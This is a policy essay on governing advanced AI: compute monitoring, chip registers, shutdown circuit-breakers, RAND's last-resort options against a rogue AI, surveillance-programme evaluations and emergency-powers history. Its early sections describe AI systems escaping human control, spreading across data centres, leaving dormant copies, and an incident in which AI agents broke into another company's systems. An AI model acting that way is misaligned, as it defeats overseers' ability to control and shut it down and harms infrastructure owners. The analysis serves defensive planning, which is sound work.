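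Even the deployable tools are imprecise. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but researchers measured this in data centres whose operators had no reason to disguise their work. If the software were equally accurate on both kinds of work, and one job in 100 were AI training, it would raise about five false alarms for every correct one. Monitoring electricity use reveals a large cluster but not whether it is training a model or simulating the climate, and Ansari found no published error rates for this method.

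On-chip meters would be more precise, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for the new chips to become common enough. A programme that began in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. Aschenbrenner expects a government AGI project to exist several years before then, and manufacturers would keep selling chips without the meters in the meantime.

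A treaty can get around this by relying on human inspectors and on turning chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would combine inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and on-chip mechanisms. It could also slow the connections between chips so that the chips could run existing models but not train large new ones. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

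Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient at declared sites, because shutdown is always available as a fallback. They leave aside the legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles. Shutdown would also be very disruptive, since the same data centre may serve hospitals and banks. With present technology, a government could stop known data centres quite reliably, but would have trouble stopping only the dangerous work inside them. This is a serious problem for targeted regulation as well as centralised control, because enforcing a narrow rule requires tools that can distinguish forbidden work from permitted work.

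### Circuit-breakers and escalation

These controls are meant to prevent a disaster. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) considers what to do once an AI system is already operating outside human control. Its framework lists five kinds of infrastructure that such a system needs to survive, roughly in order of how much harm a shutdown would do to people: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and power generation and distribution.

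Gruetzemacher then sorts incidents into three severity classes. In Class 0, the response affects at most one facility, for example when a developer isolates a system or shuts down one data centre. Class 1 justifies restrictions on infrastructure, such as closing cloud regions, cutting network links or recalling robots. Class 2 justifies an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power, even though this could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. As a rule of thumb, officials should use a class of measures only when the damage from the AI is roughly as large as the damage those measures would cause.

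The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, would probably count as Class 0, because Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without anyone shutting down shared infrastructure. Gruetzemacher expects a large jump between Class 0 and Class 1. A system that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three.

The right response also depends on whether the system is working against people. Accidents happen when automated systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise, as in a stock-market flash crash. Such accidents need circuit-breakers that are automatic, ready in advance and easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading, and emergency shutdown systems in nuclear reactors work on the same principle. A breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected.

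Controlling an AI that deliberately resists requires escalating measures. Officials authorise each step, and more senior officials approve the harsher ones. Every step stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because a dormant copy might otherwise restart when the network comes back. According to Gruetzemacher, circuit-breakers are politically easy and could go into service now, while escalating measures require authority that governments usually reserve for national security.

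The framework omits detection, which may be the hardest part. Officials would have to decide whether they faced an accident or an adversary, possibly within minutes and with little evidence. If they mistook an adversary for an accident, they might reconnect everything too soon. Treating a software fault as an attack could leave a country without networks for weeks. Gruetzemacher acknowledges these gaps and also concedes that once a system had spread abroad, no single country could contain it without help or violating other states' sovereignty.

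Better resilience would make an emergency shutdown less harmful, and therefore easier to authorise when needed. Gruetzemacher would begin with food supplies, medicines and backup power. Governments could also require large power stations to have a physical off switch that nobody can override remotely, and robots to operate only with regular authorisation from equipment under human control.

### RAND's assessment of the last resorts

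In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world.

| Option | Verdict | Expected collateral harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Probably not viable | Massive damage to power grids and other infrastructure, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
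| Global internet shutdown | Might slow or contain the AI, but unlikely to be complete | Severe disruption of finance, industry, public safety, traffic control and the armed forces |
| Specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue AI or hunt it | Relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative | Less damage to infrastructure, but the tools might themselves escape control |

A single nuclear explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts it tenfold, so the data centres might survive while the power grid failed. The explosions would look to other nuclear powers like the start of a nuclear attack. Vermeer adds that the pulse might weaken people's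 ability to fight back more than it damaged the AI.

The internet cannot be shut down from a single point. Vermeer considered disrupting the system that routes traffic, disabling the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting exchange points and submarine cables. The directory is probably the easiest target for the United States, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its top level are headquartered there. But the directory is mainly a convenience for humans, and a capable AI might manage without it. Physical disconnection would be more robust, but there are over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic without stopping it completely.

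Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet. Disconnecting the world from an adversary that can look for other routes is a much larger task than the national network shutdowns that governments have carried out many times for political reasons.

The AI tools would either use up the computing resources that the rogue AI needed or find and delete its copies. They might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computing power it could find. But tools restricted tightly enough for people to control might be too weak to defeat it.

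Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He
 deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would often be preferable if officials knew where the AI was. Barnett and colleagues think an AI confined to data centres would be fairly easy to shut down, but they are unsure whether anyone could stop one that had spread widely across personal computers.

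One problem with sweeping emergency powers over the whole internet is that governments would be most tempted to use them after an AI had spread, when they would be least likely to work. The power to close a particular data centre quickly is much more useful, and a legislature can define it much more narrowly.

### How long chip control would last

Monitoring is easiest while dangerous AI needs very large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

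Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips today. If the number needed falls by a factor *r* each year, the time until *N* chips are enough is

t = ln(100,000 ÷ N) ÷ ln r

| Yearly fall in chips needed | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Time until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 11 months | 2 years 8 months |
| 4-fold | 1 year 8 months | 5 years |
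| 2-fold | 3 years 4 months | 10 years |

The first row probably exaggerates the speed. Epoch AI's figure measures the price users pay for a given result from a model, and part of the fall in price may come from cheaper chips or smaller profits rather than from needing fewer chips. The slower rates are only illustrations. On the other hand, the calculation assumes chips of today's quality, while newer chips do more work per watt, so a 10-megawatt building will hold more computing power every year.

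Even at the fourfold rate, the capability would become undetectable by satellite in under two years, well before on-chip meters could be widespread. A register would remain useful for longer, because tracking a chip from the factory works equally well whether its owner has 100 chips or 100,000. It would mainly miss chips sold before it began, which is a good reason to start one early.

Aarne and Petrie reply that falling costs also help the largest developers, who can use the same improvements to build even better models. Whoever has the most compute should stay ahead and could use that lead to develop defences. Regulators would then need to govern only the most advanced models at any given time, and could let older capabilities spread. This is a good answer where better AI produces better defence, as it may in software security, but it is much weaker for a pathogen with no treatment yet.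 It does not work for a worldwide halt, whose supporters want to hold capabilities below a fixed limit and would have no advancing frontier to supply the defences.

Open-weight releases also weaken control, because people who download a model can skip the training that requires a huge cluster. Barnett and colleagues judge limits on open release to be technically ready, but such limits come too late for models already public.

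The spare hardware in homes and offices then matters. Aarne and Petrie would exempt consumer graphics chips from control, partly because officials could not realistically recall the ones already in use. They think this is acceptable as long as developers keep the weights of powerful models secure, which is a large assumption. If small amounts of compute turned out to be dangerous, they would rely on police and intelligence agencies equipped with AI. That would bring back Bostrom's problem of monitoring a very large number of people, which a chip register would do little to solve.

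### Abuse, single points of failure and narrow rules

The designers of these controls are fairly open about how governments could misuse them. O'Gara's team warns that regulators with too much information about chips and too much power to restrict them could suppress legitimate business or infringe personal freedom. Aarne and Petrie say that a comprehensive worldwide regime would have "significant potential for abuse". Barnett and colleagues describe their measures as a major expansion of governmental authority, but argue that waiting until dangerous AI is in use would require much more invasive measures.

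Aarne and Petrie suggest protections such as putting enforcement functions only in specialised AI chips, never in personal devices, and always leaving small clusters free to run any computation. They also suggest that a chip could accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that all of them would have to agree before anyone could disable it. This licensing protection works between countries, but it would not stop a government from sending police to a domestic data centre.

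Central control also creates single points of failure. A design that puts all enforcement in one processor is easier to protect physically, but Ansari notes that one successful attack on that processor defeats the whole mechanism. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could secretly free its own chips from a common ruleset, then use its veto to keep the others bound. If rule updates expire and the states cannot agree on new ones, every chip might lock at once. Intruders can also exploit access built for officials, as hackers did with wiretap systems in telephone networks.

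A narrow statute could still adopt many of the measures that are ready now. A civilian agency could keep a register of data-centre AI chips, with a legal ban on using the register for other purposes. Cloud companies could verify their largest customers and report when a customer approached a set number of chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code. Inspectors could visit facilities above a published size. The statute could require large data centres and power stations to install and test physical shutdown controls, and a court could promptly review any order to use them.

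Location checks would fit the same approach once they worked, perhaps as a condition for exporting chips. Discretionary chip licences would fit only if the law specified exactly when an owner was entitled to a renewal and let the owner challenge a refusal before the chips stopped working.

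## Evaluations of mass surveillance programmes

The earlier calculation about finding a few plotters among millions of people used invented error rates. Governments have run real programmes of this kind, and a few reviewers with security clearances have read the secret files. In the best documented programme, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, collected the telephone records of most people in the country from late 2001. The public learned of this in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents to the press.

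### Bulk telephone records

The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The NSA kept the records for five years. Before an analyst could search them, one of 22 officials had to decide there was reasonable suspicion that a number, the "seed", was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then see everyone in contact with the seed, everyone in contact with those people, and everyone in contact with that second group. If each person had 100 contacts and none of them overlapped, one seed would lead to a million people (100³) at the third step.

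The programme was attractive because a search could expose a go-between. Without such a search, if suspect A sometimes called an innocent-looking B, investigators might never ask for B's records, and so never learn that B was also in touch with suspect C.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is a US agency with five seats, no more than three of which may be held by one party. For its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the members took classified briefings and examined all twelve investigations that the intelligence agencies had listed as the programme's successes. They asked what the records had contributed to each case and whether a narrower request to a telephone company would have produced the same result. Some cases count in more than one row of the table.

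| What the records contributed | Cases out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 |
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Helped to rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Arguably identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

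The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome. It also concluded that Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law the government relied on, did not authorise the programme. The board recommended ending the programme, though two of its five members disagreed.

Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered the plot by monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, after an unknown person in the United States wrote to the courier for advice on explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi and put him under constant surveillance. The telephone records later supplied a new number for one of Zazi's accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about.

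The one suspect in the fourth row was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. The records linked his phone to a number in Somalia that the NSA was tracking. But the FBI had investigated him before, and his number had already come up in other open investigations. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the collection had been illegal, and added that officials' public statements about its importance to the Moalin case did not match the classified record.

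Defenders also argued that the programme might have prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001. One of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had telephoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego, and the NSA had listened to the calls without knowing where they came from. PCLOB replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American telephone companies who was calling it. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had a US visa but failed to tell the FBI.

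Some officials compared the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having even if there has never been a fire. The comparison is reasonable for rare disasters, since a programme that prevented one terrible attack every fifty years would look useless for most of that time. But there were terrorist plots during these years, and the programme gave no advance warning of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the attempted car bombing in Times Square.

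*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (2014), by Peter Bergen and colleagues at the think tank New America, reached a similar result from public records. It examined what had started the investigations of 225 people charged with terrorism in the United States since September 2001. Bulk telephone records played an identifiable part in at most 1.8% of cases, and NSA surveillance of foreigners abroad in 4.4%. Informants, tips from families and communities, and other traditional methods started most of the investigations. The public record did not always show how an investigation began, and a count of prosecutions leaves out plots that intelligence agencies disrupted abroad.

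### The narrower successor

In 2015 Congress replaced the NSA's bulk collection with a more targeted system. The telephone companies kept the records, a court approved each search term, and the NSA received records of contacts up to two steps away from it. This met many of the objections to the old programme, but the new system was hardly more useful. In PCLOB's 2020 review, two members stated that it had cost over $100 million in three years, and two others wrote that it had led to only 15 intelligence reports, two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. The NSA also kept receiving records that it should not have had.

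The review attributes part of the low yield to changes in technology since the first programme began. The NSA had already shut the system down by the time the review appeared. Limits on a power can reduce harm to bystanders without making the underlying method work better, so targeted measures must also be shown to be effective.

### Section 702

The monitoring that exposed Zazi came under a different law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the agencies make US communications companies hand over the calls, emails and messages of chosen foreigners abroad. A special court, which meets in secret, approves the general procedures once a year but not each target. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Despite this number, PCLOB has never classed the programme as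 bulk collection, because the agencies must have a reason for choosing each target.

Reviewers have consistently judged the Section 702 programme more useful than the collection of telephone records. In 2023, members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) disagreed about most reforms but, as Lawfare recounts, unanimously wanted Congress to renew the law because of its value. PCLOB's staff-written *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) reaches the same view, and credits the programme with helping to capture terrorists, defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks and intercept drug shipments. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained information from the programme. That figure measures how much the agencies use the programme, not what would have happened without it, and the best examples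 remain classified.

The agencies inevitably also collect messages that Americans exchange with the targets. The FBI can search the stored messages for a particular American without a warrant, but the evidence that these searches are valuable is much weaker. The FBI ran close to five million of them from 2019 to 2022, and the 2023 board received little justification for them, according to extracts published by the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group. The board's majority concluded that the government had not shown the searches to be nearly as valuable as the programme overall. The 2026 staff report disagrees, citing threats to life and infrastructure that the searches helped to avert.

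*The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that Section 702 was repealed automatically on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not renewed it. Talks had collapsed after a dispute over one of President Trump's appointments, according to *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Surveillance under Section 702 continues because existing court approvals stay in force until they expire, and the court had reportedly granted a one-year approval in March. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can go on until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the person was working for a foreign power.

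Some members of both parties want to restore the law before the new Congress takes office, possibly by adding it to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expects the incoming Democratic majority to insist on reforms if the decision waits until then. More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defence bill and want searches about Americans to require a warrant. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the law in the bill.

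Congress has had to revisit Section 702 several times because the law has an expiry date, and this led to real changes in 2024. However, the expiry date limits surveillance less than it appears to if surveillance can continue for nine months after the law lapses. In June, two committee chairmen asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

### The British verdict on bulk powers

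In 2016 David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, reached a much more favourable conclusion about bulk collection. Parliament was debating four powers: intercepting communications in bulk, acquiring telephone and internet records in bulk, holding large datasets about the population, and hacking many devices at once. Anderson's small team, which included a technical expert and a former senior police investigator, had access to secret material. It studied about 60 cases and asked whether the intelligence agencies could have managed without each power. The team found a proven operational case for the first three powers, and a distinct but not yet proven case for bulk hacking. Alternatives sometimes existed but were often slower, more dangerous or more intrusive.

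The British verdict differs from PCLOB's partly because the two reviews covered different powers. The American telephone programme served only counterterrorism, and in 2012 the NSA searched its records with fewer than 300 seeds. The British powers also supported work on cyberattacks, foreign espionage and organised crime. In 2015, MI5, the domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to use its bulk communications data. It kept the data for one year, whereas the NSA kept its records for five. Bulk interception, which includes the content of messages and concentrates on communications overseas, has more in common with Section 702 than with a database of everybody's telephone records.

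The reviewers also had different tasks. PCLOB weighed any unique benefit against the loss of privacy, and it expected strong evidence because the programme affected nearly every American. Anderson was asked whether the powers were operationally necessary, not whether their safeguards were adequate or whether Parliament should grant them, so a programme could pass the British test and fail the American one. Both reviewers relied on the agencies to supply cases, which probably made the programmes look more useful than they were. PCLOB's negative finding is therefore more persuasive than a positive one would have been, because the agencies had every reason to put forward their best twelve cases.

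### Costs to people who are not suspects

PCLOB predicted in 2014 that bulk collection would discourage lawful but sensitive conversations, such as those between journalists and their sources, but did not measure the effect. Two studies used the Snowden disclosures as a natural experiment, because people suddenly learned about surveillance that had been going on for years.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker asked people to rate how likely each of a set of search terms was to get them into trouble with the US government. They then compared Google search volumes in the United States and its main trading partners before and after the Snowden disclosures of June 2013, and found that searches for the riskier terms fell. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) examined views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects,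 such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. Views had been rising before the disclosures, but then dropped by nearly 30% and continued on a downward trend.

Neither study had data on individual readers, and interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news. Almost all the readers were innocent, and an informed public debate about terrorism depends on people being willing to look things up, even if reading less about car bombs is not a great loss in itself.

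The effects of far harsher surveillance seem to have lasted for decades. By 1989 the East German Stasi had about 189,000 informers in a country of some 16 million people. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, by Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, compares counties that had many informers per head with counties that had few. Because the Stasi might have sent more informers to places that were already troubled, the paper concentrates on neighbouring counties on opposite sides of an administrative border. These counties were otherwise similar but had different numbers of informers, because the Stasi's district offices differed in how heavily they recruited.

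After reunification, people in the more heavily monitored East German counties trusted others less, had lower incomes, and were more likely to be unemployed and less likely to be self-employed. Comparing counties across district borders cannot rule out every other difference between the districts. Stasi informers were neighbours and colleagues, and the state imprisoned its critics, so it would be wrong to expect similar damage from a database of telephone records. The study is a better guide to what a freedom tag might do under a bad government.

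### Abuse by officials

The clearest American record of abuse comes from a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran secret operations, called COINTELPRO, to disrupt political groups as well as watch them. The operations began with the Communist Party and spread to civil rights organisations, the Ku Klux Klan, Black nationalist groups and student opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people dismissed from their jobs and encouraged violence between rival groups. They bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and posted him a tape with a letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

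The Church Committee called the FBI's COINTELPRO "a sophisticated vigilante operation". It also found that the FBI had at one time listed at least 26,000 people to detain in a national emergency. Activists, rather than Congress or the courts, exposed the operations when they burgled an FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971 and sent its files to newspapers. The FBI formally ended COINTELPRO within weeks.

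Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978 to prevent a repetition of abuses such as the FBI's COINTELPRO. In 2014, PCLOB thought that Section 702 would be a relatively poor tool for repressing dissent, because it prohibits the agencies from targeting Americans. That was a sensible reading of the rules on collection, but the problems came from searches of data already collected. EPIC (2023), a privacy group, quotes PCLOB's later finding that improper searches related to civil unrest "numbered in the tens of thousands" between November 2020 and December 2021. The Brennan Center lists baseless searches for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. There is no sign of covert campaigns against dissidents like COINTELPRO's, but the searches were still function creep, and they happened despite a court, written procedures and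 several layers of oversight.

Reforms seem to have helped. The FBI ran 57,094 searches about Americans in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The Justice Department now audits every search, and 98.5% of searches from April to November 2024 complied with the rules. At that rate, the 2025 total would include about 110 improper searches. PCLOB's staff worry that some agents now avoid useful searches because they fear punishment for mistakes. Searches concerning politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, which may or may not reflect misuse.

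President Trump dismissed several of PCLOB's members. A district court ruled the dismissals unlawful, and the government appealed. By April 2026 the board had only one member left, as Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that the 2026 staff report is therefore really the work of one person. The report's statistics come mostly from official audits and look reasonably sound, but no quorum of the board has voted on its conclusion that the country is safer with Section 702.

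### When outsiders use the government's access

A system that gives officials access to private communications may also give access to criminals and foreign spies. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government listen when it had legal authority. Each chip had its own secret key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it, so neither could decrypt calls alone. With every call, the chip sent a short block of data that identified it to investigators. The receiving chip would not work unless a 16-bit checksum showed that the block was valid.

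In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that a user could try random identifier blocks until one passed the Clipper chip's 16-bit checksum. The checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so this took less than an hour on average. The user then had strong encryption and the government had a useless identifier, so Clipper's escrow would have worked mainly against people who were not trying to avoid it. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and the administration gave up the plan.

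In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Blaze and 14 other security experts, including Harold Abelson and Ronald Rivest, applied the lessons to new demands for access to encrypted messages. They gave three technical objections:

- Good systems throw away each key after use, so that a thief who steals today's key cannot read yesterday's messages. Guaranteed access would require somebody to keep the keys.
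- Access makes software more complicated, and complexity creates flaws.
- Whoever stores the keys becomes an extremely attractive target.

Their other difficulty was that if American officials can demand access, so can officials in every other country where the product is sold, and a company has no technical way to limit access to governments that respect rights.

A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap a line. In 2024, investigators discovered that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese state, had broken into several of the largest companies. By the end of the year, the White House had counted nine affected companies. The group copied the call records of a great many people, listened to the calls of a smaller number, mostly in government or politics, and took information about court-ordered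 wiretaps that could reveal which Chinese agents the FBI was watching. Abolishing the wiretap systems would not have kept the group out, because it also exploited ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, but those systems held especially valuable information.

### Applying the evidence to AI

The telephone programme failed largely because terrorists are rare and their calls look much like anyone else's. Monitoring large training runs avoids both problems, since few companies can carry them out and the clusters are hard to hide. It is closer to Section 702, where agencies choose targets and state a reason for each, than to a database of everyone's calls. It should still meet PCLOB's test of unique value. If chip sales records and site visits already reveal a training run, a continuous feed of every customer's activity may add very little.

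The record of counterterrorism applies more directly to misuse, because a dangerous person running an open-weight model at home is hard to distinguish from the harmless majority. Monitoring everyone's chatbot conversations would probably also discourage people from asking about illness, politics or the law, as the Snowden disclosures discouraged some Wikipedia readers.

AI could make surveillance more effective than these evaluations suggest. The NSA's analysts followed a few hundred seeds a year and looked only at call records. Software that can read and compare billions of messages might find connections they missed, so the poor results of 2014 and 2020 do not prove that a future system would fail. The same software would also remove a limit on abuse, because a government using it would need far fewer willing helpers. The Stasi had to recruit roughly one informer for every 87 people, and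 some of COINTELPRO's work required agents to listen to tapes.

Clipper and Salt Typhoon are most relevant to chips that need a government licence to keep running. Someone who stole the licensing keys might be able to shut down a country's data centres or authorise chips that should be off. A regulator that collected unreleased model weights for inspection would create another target, perhaps the most valuable in the world. The regulator could avoid much of this danger by inspecting models on the developer's premises and keeping only totals, such as the number of chips at a site and the computation they performed.

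## Case histories of emergency powers and state takeovers

Governments facing a sudden crisis tend to act first and argue about the legal basis later. Scholars disagree about how far the law can or should restrain them.

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend wide discretion for the executive. Their *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* compares the US responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial collapse of 2008. Both times Congress gave the president large new powers. Posner and Vermeule think politics explains this better than constitutional rules do, and they call such grants of power "practically inevitable" in a passage quoted in Lawfare's *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition*. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, they justify this discretion by arguing that the executive can act quickly and decisively when courts defer. They accept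 that officials will violate some rights, but think violations that would be intolerable in normal times may be worth accepting when the stakes are higher.

In *Deference to the executive in the United States after September 11*, Posner responds to the legal scholar Stephen Holmes's objection that an executive bound by rules makes better decisions in a crisis. Hospital emergency teams, for example, follow strict protocols because they have no time to think everything through. *Manufactured Emergencies* suggests a compromise in which courts stop deferring to the executive if they have reason to believe officials invented or grossly exaggerated the emergency.

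In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that government grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to its former size. The Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* calls this a ratchet effect, in which hasty "temporary" measures last for years or decades.

Oren Gross and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, in *Law in Times of Crisis* (2006), doubt that a state can keep emergency rule separate from normal rule for long, because the powers used in one emergency become the starting point for the next. For extreme cases, Gross suggests that officials who feel they must break the law should do so openly and let the public decide whether to excuse or punish them. This would avoid adding new powers to the law, but it depends on officials admitting what they did, which secret agencies have little reason to do.

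The seven cases below are only a loose test of these claims because they are not a random sample. Several are famous because something went wrong, and historians rarely write about emergencies that ended quietly and on schedule.

### American telephones, 1918–19

In June 1918, Postmaster General Albert Burleson urged Congress to let President Woodrow Wilson take over the country's privately owned telephones and telegraphs. According to Janson and Yoo (2013) in *The Wires Go to War*, officials warned that spies might use the wires, military secrets might leak, and a strike could paralyse the system. The House committee heard only three witnesses, all officials who already favoured permanent public ownership. Supporters conceded that there was no emergency yet but said the president needed the power in reserve. Wilson promised to use it only if there was a telegraph strike. He signed the resolution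 on 16 July and used the power six days later.

The Post Office lacked the experience and staff to run a telephone network, so the companies' managers stayed in their jobs. Burleson guaranteed AT&T, the largest company, its usual dividend, and later put a board of industry executives in charge of operations.

It is hard to tell whether the takeover protected any secrets, because the fighting ended little more than three months later. It did not prevent strikes. Telephone workers across much of New England walked out in April 1919, and Burleson replied that government employees had no right to strike.

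Burleson also used the takeover for purposes largely unrelated to the war. He had long wanted a single national system, and he approved 34 mergers between competing telephone companies. When the Commercial Cable Company refused to combine its transatlantic cables with a rival's, he removed its managers, although the war was over. His price increases came to about $50 million. He justified a new installation charge as saving labour and materials for the war, then kept a smaller version after the armistice as an ordinary commercial fee.

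The Supreme Court upheld Burleson's control of telephone rates by eight votes to one, but Congress ended the takeover. Burleson wanted the government to keep the networks, and in a December 1918 press report preserved by Utah Digital Newspapers, he called government ownership "not only sound, but practicable". By then he was losing his allies. Customers and state regulators resented the price increases, the unions wanted their private employers back, and voters had just elected a Republican Congress. The companies recovered their networks on 31 July 1919, and the Treasury paid about $13 million to cover losses.

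The 1918 resolution's expiry clause depended on the ratification of a peace treaty. The Senate later rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States did not make a separate peace with Germany until 1921. If Congress had waited for the clause to take effect, the takeover could have lasted two years longer.

Janson and Yoo think Burleson's mergers helped AT&T recover its dominance. Its market share rose from below 50% in 1907 to 80% by 1934. The temporary power had a lasting effect, but only partly the kind Higgs describes, because it strengthened a private monopoly and discredited public ownership of telephones for decades.

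### Section 706

Congress later gave presidents a standing power of the same kind in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (U.S. Code, *Title 47*), which has separate rules for radio and wire communication.

- **Radio.** The president may act after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency", or in order to keep the country neutral. He may then close radio stations or let a government department use them, for as long as he sees fit.
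- **Wires.** The president may close or take control of facilities for wire communication only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. The power ends six months after the war or threat does, or earlier if both houses of Congress pass a resolution.

President Franklin Roosevelt used the section in the Second World War, issuing an order on the use and control of radio stations three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The order stayed in force until 1947. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) nevertheless says that presidents have rarely, if ever, invoked the section.

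The section was still law in April 2026, as the U.S. Code's *War powers of President* shows. Mobile phones use radio, and fibre-optic cables carry wire communications, so a president could probably cut many people off from a data centre under it. It is less clear whether the data centre itself counts as a facility for wire communication.

The safeguards are weak. No court has to confirm the president's order. Owners are entitled to compensation if the government uses or controls their facilities, but the text does not provide for any if it closes them. An owner who rejects the president's figure receives 75% of it and has to sue for more. Congress's power to end control of the wires early may be unconstitutional, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a similar provision that bypassed the president's veto.

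### Atomic energy after 1946

The peacetime law that followed the Manhattan Project is more useful for judging how long state control lasts than the wartime programme, which writers who want a new Manhattan Project for AI usually have in mind. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 because it feared that other countries would copy the bomb. The Act moved the Army's factories and laboratories to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made the government the only lawful owner of fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that a bomb needs). It also made information about weapons and fissile material what lawyers call "born secret", meaning secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone who had never worked for the government.

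Secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, helped by spies who had worked inside the wartime project before the Act existed. The Act also cut off Britain, despite its wartime partnership with the United States, but Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

Control of materials probably did more good. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. State ownership of fissile material, and the licences and inspections that came later, may well have slowed the spread. Military alliances, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the high cost of making the material also slowed it, and nobody can separate these effects with much confidence.

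Officials also used secrecy to protect themselves. In April 1947, the commission told staff in a memorandum to withhold documents about experiments on humans that might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium, and the government did not give a full account until the 1990s. The commission had another conflict of interest after 1954, because it was supposed to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974.

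The monopoly ended in stages. Congress wanted a nuclear power industry, so in 1954 it let private companies own reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel. The secrecy rule remained in force. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, even though the writer had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

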